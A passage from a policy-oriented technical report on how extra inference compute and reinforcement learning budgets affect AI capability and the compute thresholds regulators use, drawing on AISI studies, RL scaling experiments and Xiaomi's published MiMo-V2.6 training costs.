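If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the formula puts its equivalent training compute at 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The model would then perform like one trained with ten times the American threshold, even though its actual training compute is a tenth of the amount that triggers the EU's presumption. Users could reserve the extra inference compute for the few tasks where it mattered most, rather than pay for it on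 every request.

Ord doubted that counting inference toward the threshold would solve the problem, because the result would depend on how people used a model as well as on the model itself. One possible fix was a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training enabled them to benefit from large amounts of inference. The threshold would then depend on the type of post-training, regardless of its cost.

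Ord's main reservation was that many methods reach a plateau where more inference doesn't help. A model of GPT-4's standard might gain little from most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute unless researchers first found better ways to use it. Ord thought they were making rapid progress, and pointed out that OpenAI's o3 had used 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini, without reaching a plateau. But the two models were also trained differently, so inference alone may not explain o3's improvement over o1-mini.

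Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026 with published benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP used 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while the best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Depending on which figure is used, an order of magnitude more inference replaces 0.7 to 0.9 orders of magnitude of training compute, which is no worse than Ord's rule of thumb.

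The estimates differ on how far extra inference compute can replace training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concluded that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP was unlikely to match one trained with 10^27. However, the data are limited, and the training compute of most closed models is an estimate. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, the method AlphaCode used. It counts tokens rather than compute, and a token from a smaller model usually takes less compute, so matching a larger model may take less inference compute than the token counts imply. On most of the benchmarks, the token budget at which scores peaked grew over time, as Ord expected.

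Developers can also use extra inference to train new models. Ord describes a cycle in which a developer runs a model at great length, trains a new model to produce the same results quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used a version of this method to train AlphaGo Zero to play Go. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given level on a standard set of benchmarks has been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year, though the estimates vary enormously. If the cost of generating good training examples falls as quickly, a dollar threshold will miss more of this work each year.

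### Giving the same model a larger budget

Exchange rates usually compare different models, so differences in design and data can distort them. Testing one model with two compute budgets is cleaner. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the largest recent study of this kind. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts at each task. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up and let the model submit another answer after the first. In half the attempts, the scaffold also showed the model whether its answer was right.

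The next table compares the largest budget that evaluators typically use with the much larger one that McFadyen and colleagues allowed.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
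| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain. Each varied between models by almost as much as its average, and the FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is fewer than two problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small because evaluators already allow large budgets for them. AISI reports elsewhere that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger barely improved performance.

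Letting models resubmit answers often helped more than giving them a longer run. It raised their success rate by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one. When they scored only the first or last answer from the attempts without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. The generous scoring is fair for some dangerous tasks, such as hacking, because a hacker knows when an attack has worked and can keep the model trying until it does.

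Hacking is also where larger budgets have helped most consistently. In AISI's earlier tests of ten models on 71 short hacking challenges, which McFadyen and colleagues drew on, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of such challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. It cautions that its samples are too small to establish the true success rates. In May 2026, AISI explained that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it estimates the longest task they can reliably complete, because without that limit they succeed too often for it to calculate the figure.

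A low token limit can hide an ability almost completely. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model called Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 attempts at a set of construction tasks when it was limited to 115,000 tokens. It often used them all on reasoning. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The model could already do much of the work but had run out of tokens, so an exchange rate that assumed steady improvement would not have predicted such a large jump.

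More spending does not always help, even within one field. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares an offensive security benchmark, Cybench, with a defensive one, BOTS. To isolate the effect of the budget, the study checked what each model's completed run would have achieved if stopped earlier. On Cybench, success rose with spending, though unevenly. On BOTS, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than several competitors.

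### Whether a cheap improvement can skip a generation

Heim and Koessler expected post-training to have limited effects on which models regulators should worry about, because the ranking of models would stay much the same even if they all improved. They argued in 2024 that better techniques were unlikely to let a model "skip multiple generations" and match others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some techniques work better on larger models.

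Davidson and colleagues had already recorded one partial exception. GPT-3.5 with the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with simple prompts on a coding benchmark, although GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train. The exception is partial because the jump was one model generation on one test, and GPT-4 could have used the same scaffold.

Newer results mostly support Heim and Koessler's claim about the ranking. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with about nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, though on another benchmark the smaller model gained more. Laber and colleagues tested five sizes of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on simple problems of adjustable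 length. Despite similar post-training, the smallest could typically add about 26 numbers correctly, and the largest about 364.

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network is a more realistic test. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. With a 59% improvement, GPT-4o would still have completed fewer than three steps, so a tenfold budget could not have closed the gap between these two models, released 18 months apart.

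Pre-training should not get credit for that whole gap, because the newer models also had more and better post-training, including training to reason at length. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models stopped improving on FrontierMath at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. If post-training helped the later models keep improving at larger budgets, then it was part of what made the new generation better, and Heim and Koessler were wrong to treat it as an addition to abilities that pre-training had largely determined.

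Their argument also gives little support to a fixed compute threshold written into law. If new techniques improve every model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, the models' ranking does not change, but a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can now do what legislators expected of one trained with 10^26.

Heim and Koessler proposed a safety buffer, with the threshold set about an order of magnitude below the level regulators consider dangerous. By later estimates, that would cover the tenfold gain from reasoning training, or a roughly 16- to 25-fold increase in inference. It would not cover mathematics and coding if Pistillo and Villalobos are right that extra inference in those areas can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute. A buffer large enough to cover them would lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 10^23 or 10^22, and developers had already trained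 hundreds of models above 10^23 when Pistillo and Villalobos wrote.

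## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning budgets

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a reinforcement learning budget better than comparisons between finished models can. Researchers take one base model, keep the data and method constant, and record how the score changes as they increase the budget. Nearly all of this work uses mathematics, code or games, because a program can easily check the answers.

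### One step of RL

Most of the experiments use a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that repeats the same short cycle hundreds or thousands of times:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem in a batch.
2. A program scores every answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average score for the same problem.
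4. It adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

The comparison gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success has more influence than a common failure. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from problems it always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these are the problems the model most needs to learn from to go beyond its existing ability.

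Most of the hardware in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers. In a typical run for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 chips to generate answers and 16 to update the model. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, and each answer could be up to about 14,000 tokens long.

Training on a token, however, takes about three times as many FLOP as writing it, so if the algorithm trains on every answer, updating the model accounts for roughly three-quarters of the FLOP. Because chips run far below their peak speed when a model writes one token after another, a dollar of RL probably buys fewer FLOP than a dollar of pre-training, so a compute threshold gives RL less weight than a cost threshold would.

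### Forecasting the result of a larger budget

Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether developers could forecast the result of a large RL run from its early stages. In experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), they found that scores from stable training methods followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- C is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours.
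- R(C) is the score at that point, meaning the share of the model's answers that are right on 1,000 problems held back from training.
- R₀ is the score before RL.
- A is the ceiling, which the score approaches however long training continues.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs.

In the main test, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, fitted a curve to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and then trained for another 50,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast and levelled off near the predicted ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual formula for pre-training, did much worse. Fitted to the same early data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

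The forecast holds for only one recipe, a particular combination of algorithm and settings, and recipes have different performance ceilings. In one early comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes broke down altogether, including one based on DeepSeek's that became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, so further spending on it would have been wasted.

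Two of the published curves, both for the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same kind of problem, show how equal budgets can produce unequal models. In one recipe, the model writes 768 answers per step (A = 61%, C_mid = 2,542, B = 1.92). In the other, it writes 2,048 (A = 64.5%, C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70). The scores below are calculated from these values using the formula, assuming a starting score of 30%.

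| RL compute (GPU-hours) | 768 answers per step | 2,048 answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 54% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

With 5,000 GPU-hours each, one model scores 17 points higher than the other, but by 50,000 it has fallen behind. Raising the budget from 20,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds less than one point under the first recipe and about eight under the second. A rule that required a new safety test after every 20,000 GPU-hours would therefore keep requiring tests of the model trained with the first recipe long after it had nearly stopped improving.

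The forecasts are also less reliable when the test problems differ from the training problems. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, fitted curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The curves predicted mathematics scores well, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves only to the kind of problems the model was training on.

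### How the base model changes the return on RL

The size and quality of the base model matter at least as much as the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to Llama-4 Scout, the larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by systematically varying pre-training and RL together. They used chess because doing this with large language models would have been too expensive. They pre-trained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about possible moves, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. The experiment covered 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, using models with 20 million to 680 million parameters.

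Pre-training loss, measured on games the model had not seen, predicted the score after RL almost perfectly. Among models with the same RL compute, those with lower loss nearly always scored higher. The rank correlation strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the RL compute used for the comparison rose from 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP. Shen and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula:

score after RL = level predicted from pre-training loss + slope × log₁₀(RL compute ÷ reference compute)

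Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to a given model's score, and that number tends to be larger for models with more pre-training data (correlation 0.84). A strong base model thus scores higher at any given RL budget and improves faster as the budget grows. This relationship applies only before scores level off.

Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained a language model with 1 billion parameters and applied RL to 14 versions of it, saved at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens into pre-training. They caution against using the chess figures to predict results for language models, since chess needs a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and every move can be verified exactly. The direction of the result is more likely to carry over to language models than its size.

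Their formula also gives the most efficient way to divide a total budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. Ignoring the fine-tuning in between, an RL share of 25% equals a third of the pre-training compute, which is the ratio the EU uses for outside modifiers. An efficient developer in this setting would therefore pass that ratio just by having a larger budget, and the formula has no jump in ability at that point.

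Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, held the RL budget roughly constant and varied how much of it went to writing answers, updating the model and grading. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems using LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. When a simple rule did the grading, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward with about 72% of the compute going to updates. When a second model graded the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, because the grader used part of the budget.

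These differences hardly showed up on separate mathematics tests. The best run for each type of grading got between 69.8% and 71.4% of 500 questions right, and this 1.6-point spread is smaller than the expected sampling error for that many questions. This gives some support to counting a single total, since quite different ways of spending it produced nearly the same scores. But the comparison covers only the best runs, so it doesn't show how much a developer would lose by dividing the budget badly. Wilhelm and Kao recommend that developers report the three parts along with the total.

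### Whether RL adds new abilities

A rising score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems or that it more consistently solves problems it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring everything the model can do.

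They found that RL raised pass@1, but the base model caught up with and then overtook the RL model as the number of attempts grew. This happened across several model families and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B at successive stages of RL training on competition mathematics.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
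|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Both trends can occur at once. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. It scores 10% on a single attempt and almost certainly solves both within 256 attempts. If RL raises its chance on one problem to 90% and lowers its chance on the other to zero, it scores 45% on a single attempt but can never solve the other problem, however many attempts it gets.

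The table also shows that gains on training problems can overstate the return on spending. The last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on unseen ones. DAPO, a more expensive algorithm that generated three to six times as many answers per batch as the others, scored 26.5% on the unseen problems, compared with 28.1% for the cheaper RLOO.

A model with 256 attempts at a mathematics problem may guess the answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in one set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. Guessing can't explain the coding results either, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

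Later work has repeated the finding. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had solved only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts. Factual recall follows a related pattern. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), RL makes facts that a model already holds much easier to retrieve, but the RL-trained model's lead over the base model shrinks as the number of attempts approaches 256.

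### Replies from longer and better-guided training

One objection to Yue and colleagues' result is that they stopped training too early. ProRL, a 2025 project that Khatri and colleagues describe, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies that went beyond the base model's. *BroRL* (2025) instead increases the number of answers per problem, and proves that this makes the learning signal more reliable. Yue and colleagues had tried a version of this, and going from 8 answers to 32 helped a little, but the base model still overtook the RL model after enough attempts. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, training for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stalled raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

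Other replies change what the model learns from. Cai and colleagues gave each model worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then applied RL, and repeated the process three times. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The small number of worked solutions seems to explain the difference, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation, unlike RL, extended what a model could solve. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) got a similar result by giving partial credit. A small model produced the desired response about 0.5% of the time before training. RL failed when only a perfect response earned a reward, but with partial credit the rate rose to nearly 50%.

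Cheng and colleagues found that the same RL training could raise or lower pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. On most tests, particularly in mathematics, RL lowered pass@1024 but raised pass@1, the share solved in a single attempt. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, it raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

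They also showed mathematically that pass@k cannot settle the dispute. If a base model uses the right strategy once in 100,000 attempts, it will probably fail 1,024 times in a row. If RL then makes that strategy common, the model will appear to have gained an ability it technically already had. Shen and colleagues observed something like this in chess, where they could calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it also promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it strengthened some wrong moves too.

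### Tasks with many steps

The case that RL creates new abilities is strongest for agents, which act, see the result and act again. Yue and colleagues had suggested that training agents this way might be an exception to the pattern they found, and several experiments in 2026 support this. *KARL* (2026) used RL to train a model to search for information. After three rounds, the model did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that an RL-trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the reverse of the usual result in mathematics. Fine-tuning on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so the gain must have come from the agent's own trial and error.

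Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, examined where such gains come from and found that the RL model was much better at recovering from mistakes but no better at choosing individual actions. In matched situations, it chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time on a coding task and 42.8% on a simple navigation game. Starting just after an error, however, it finished the coding task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. The advantage shrank or disappeared when the agents had only a few turns, because recovery takes time.

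The distinction between reliability and ability is less useful for long tasks. A base model may be capable of every step and still have almost no chance of completing the whole task. If a task has ten steps and allows no mistakes, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish it about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. Most users would call that improvement a new ability, even though the model could already do each step.

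### Training on a single example

If RL mainly brings out what a base model can already do, it might need very little data. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, including an algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. The best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 questions, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. The sail problem was not hard, and its official answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of about 12.7).

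Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain from some examples, and from the full set of problems, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, which has little to do with mathematics. Encouraging more varied output without rewarding correct answers raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points. The base model's score of 36% therefore understated what it could do.

The result has been hard to generalise. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen problem can improve reasoning in several subjects, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that the method worked only when the model was already well suited to the task.

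Training on one example did not save compute, because the model wrote 1,024 answers to the same problem at every step, or about 2 million answers over 2,000 steps. Under a trigger based on data spending, the run would have counted for almost nothing, while under one based on compute it would have counted about as much as ordinary RL. Compute was the better guide in this case, since training on one example gave the same result as ordinary RL.

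### What an RL budget can tell a regulator

If Yue and colleagues are right about most RL, a regulator could learn a lot by testing the base model with many attempts at each task. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this approach. It applied RL to early versions of a model and found that those with a higher pass@k before RL generally did better after it. The RL budget would then mainly indicate how consistently the finished model could use abilities the earlier test had revealed.

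That consistency can still change the risk. It matters least where a user can try repeatedly and recognise success, as a hacker often can, because a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts may be good enough. It matters more where a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to notice, since someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure can't run 256 versions and pick the one that works. A regulator could therefore have good reason to re-test a model after RL even if it had learned nothing new.

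The results for agents make re-testing more important, because a test of the base model could miss tasks it almost never completes. They also suggest that the type of RL matters as much as the amount. A budget spent on long tasks with tools is more likely to extend what a model can do than the same budget spent on single-answer mathematics, and a compute total does not distinguish between them.

Within one company, RL spending can be quite informative. A developer that has fitted a curve to results from its own recipe and base model can estimate how much the next doubling of RL compute will improve performance, at least on problems like those in training. A regulator could ask for that estimate as well as the total spending. Comparing two companies by their RL budgets is much less reliable, because the curves depend on the recipe and the base model, and outsiders rarely know enough about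 either.

None of these experiments measured dangerous skills, and a gain in mathematics is a poor predictor of them. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

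## What developers' published costs and scores show

Laboratory experiments can hold the base model fixed, but regulators deal with commercial models, and few companies publish the cost of any stage of training. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, is an exception. While training its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, it showed the cost of reinforcement learning (RL) on a live web page. It published the totals the following month in a technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

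### Xiaomi's RL bill

The larger model, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters but uses 42 billion of them for each token. The smaller, Flash, has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Xiaomi put both through pre-training, mid-training on examples of agents at work, a short round of fine-tuning, one long reinforcement learning (RL) run and a final round of distillation. The RL cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

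At each RL step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about two-thirds of which were coding tasks. A typical attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. For Pro, 43.8% of the cost went to generating the attempts, 43.5% to updating the weights and 12.7% to grading. Updating the weights cost about as much as generating the attempts, although it took roughly three times as many operations.

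On DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during RL and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. Flash gained more for about a third of the money, at roughly $53,000 per point against $183,000 for Pro. Points may be harder to gain from a higher starting score, so this doesn't show that Xiaomi spent Pro's budget badly. After $0.9 million of RL, Flash scored seven points higher than Pro had before RL, so the training more than made up for its smaller size on this test.

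The gains extended beyond Xiaomi's own scaffolding. In a separate experiment, the model's average DeepSWE score rose from about 50% to 66% with three agent programs it had never trained with. Franzen (2026), in *'Better than DeepSeek'*, reports that the finished Pro model scored 46 on an index run by an outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, the highest score of any model with downloadable weights. But the models generally used more tokens per task as RL went on, so users pay for part of the gain every time they run them.

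### Most of the improvement came before RL

Xiaomi's previous Pro model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. The new model scored 58.4 before RL began and 71.9 after the final distillation, slightly below its peak. About three-quarters of the improvement between generations therefore came before RL, and Xiaomi has not published the cost of those earlier stages.

Xiaomi's published figures suggest, but don't prove, that its new models use the same base models as the older ones. *MiMo V2.5 Pro*, the older large model's download page, lists the same total and active parameters as the new model, and 27 trillion training tokens. The new model's pre-training had a text stage of exactly that size, then added 3 trillion tokens that included images and audio. The smaller models, MiMo-V2.5 and the newer V2.6-Flash, match on all three figures: 310 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and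 48 trillion training tokens.

If the two models shared a base, nearly all of the 53-point jump came from work done after the main pre-training run. That is a good reason to watch what happens after pre-training, but a poor reason to watch RL spending, which accounts for about a quarter of the jump. The older model had also been through fine-tuning, large-scale RL and distillation, so the use of RL did not in itself distinguish the two generations.

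Xiaomi also ran a smaller experiment in which the starting model was certainly the same. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, on 77.4 billion tokens of data generated by MiMo, then applied RL separately in each field. Fine-tuning raised scores more than RL did on eight of the 11 tests. On SWE-bench Pro, the score rose from 32.0 to 44.6 after fine-tuning, then to 47.6 after RL. By the standard formula, the fine-tuning took about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. At $2 per GPU-hour, on chips running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, that compute would cost about $6,000, not counting the cost of generating the data.

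The change in hacking skill between the two generations was at least as large as the change in coding.

| Cybersecurity test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | V2.6-Flash | V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger a known bug) | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (Xiaomi's own test) | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 |
| SEC Bench Pro (trigger complex bugs) | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| ExploitBench (progress towards an attack) | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 |
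| ExploitGym (turn a bug into an attack) | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 |

Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the RL tasks, or about $100,000 of Pro's bill if those tasks cost the average amount. In each, the model received a program's source code and a working copy, and had to find an input that triggered a particular bug. CyberGym tests the same skill, and both new models score close to its maximum. Turning a bug into a working attack is harder, and Pro did much better than Flash at this on ExploitGym, although the two were level on CyberGym. Both trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.3 on ExploitGym.

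These scores are for the finished models, so they don't separate the effect of RL from that of the other stages. Xiaomi did track scores on its own cybersecurity test during RL, and they rose for both models. The older model's zero on that test is probably partly due to strict marking, which requires the crash to match both the bug's type and its location.

### What the $2.6 million leaves out

The RL figure covers writing, grading and learning from the attempts. It excludes mid-training, fine-tuning and the final distillation, for which Xiaomi trained several specialised teacher models.

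It also doesn't cover the work of building the tasks. Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each coding task four times while a second agent checked whether the tests had marked the attempts fairly. Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to make sure the results were stable. Another agent then looked for ways to cheat, and Xiaomi repaired the tasks and repeated the search until the agent found none. Some tasks came from employees' real requests and others from commercial data suppliers.

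The published cost also leaves out trial runs. Xiaomi compared two RL runs of Pro to decide whether to freeze the router, the part of the model that chooses which parameters handle each token. With the router unfrozen, the share of parameter groups that were hardly used rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 steps, so Xiaomi froze it. The live page showed that Pro's published run had cost $806,349 by step 12, or about $67,000 a step, according to 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the unfrozen run used batches of the same size, its 20 steps would have cost about $1.3 million, half as much as the published run.

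Pro was at step 12 on 17 September, and Xiaomi released the finished model on 21 September. If developers had two weeks to report RL spending, as they do in the EU for reaching its compute threshold, Xiaomi could have released the model before notifying the regulator.

### Two ways to turn the bill into FLOP

Pro's pre-training compute is about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula (6 × 42 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens). Its RL compute is much harder to estimate because the two usual methods give very different results.

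The first method counts tokens. Xiaomi used 2.7 to 3.7 billion of them per step, and its timeline of the run covers 30 steps, which makes 81 to 111 billion in all. The live page's figures support that step count. They work out at about $32 per million tokens, and at that price $2.6 million buys 81 billion. At eight operations per active parameter to write each token and train on it, the total is:

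8 × 42 billion × 81 to 111 billion ≈ 2.7 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is 0.4 to 0.5% of the pre-training compute.

The second method starts from chip time. Xiaomi's report prices the run in dollars, so this requires some assumptions. At $2 per GPU-hour, $2.6 million pays for 1.3 million GPU-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and averages 20% of it, then:

1.3 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.2 ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP

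That is 12% of the pre-training compute and 25 to 35 times the first estimate. At this price, the two estimates would agree only if the chips had averaged less than 1% of their peak speed.

A better-documented model gives nearly the same low figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. RL for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 95,900 GPU-hours and trained on about 18.7 billion tokens. The token method gives 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1.4% of what the chips could have done in that time. The same calculation for pre-training gives about 31%.

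Much of the difference arises because the chips that updated Olmo's weights sat idle for about 75% of the run, waiting for the model to write its attempts. The token method also misses some computation, because Xiaomi discarded every group of attempts that all passed or all failed, and after each update it had to reprocess the history of any attempt still in progress. The formula also ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the ones before it, which could add about 50% at MiMo's sequence lengths. The true number of operations probably lies between the two estimates, and a regulator could narrow the range by asking for the chips' measured speed.

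Whether Pro's RL crosses a threshold sometimes depends on whether its compute is estimated from tokens or from chip time. By either method, its $2.6 million cost is about a quarter of the $10 million in SB 1047's fine-tuning test. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a threshold of 15% of pre-training compute. The run is far below that when estimated from tokens but just short of it when estimated from chip time, and it would have crossed it if the chips had averaged 25% of peak speed rather than 20%. To reach the EU's threshold of one-third of pre-training compute, the chips would have had to average 54%, which is implausible for RL. The EU rule would not have applied anyway, since Xiaomi was modifying its own model.

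Pro also seems to fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Its pre-training and RL together come to between 7.6 and 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. To reach the threshold, mid-training would have had to use at least 6 trillion tokens, a fifth as many as pre-training, although compute for synthetic data could also count. The leading downloadable model of September 2026 may therefore have been below all of these thresholds.

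### DeepSeek's $294,000

DeepSeek provides the other published price. It made R1-Zero, an experimental model, by applying RL directly to the V3 base model without fine-tuning it first. Khatri and colleagues put this RL run at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of V3's pre-training compute. In a *Nature* paper of September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the run cost $202,000 and that all of R1's post-training, including R1-Zero, cost $294,000. These figures assume $2 per GPU-hour and exclude the base model, which DeepSeek had earlier said cost about $6 million.

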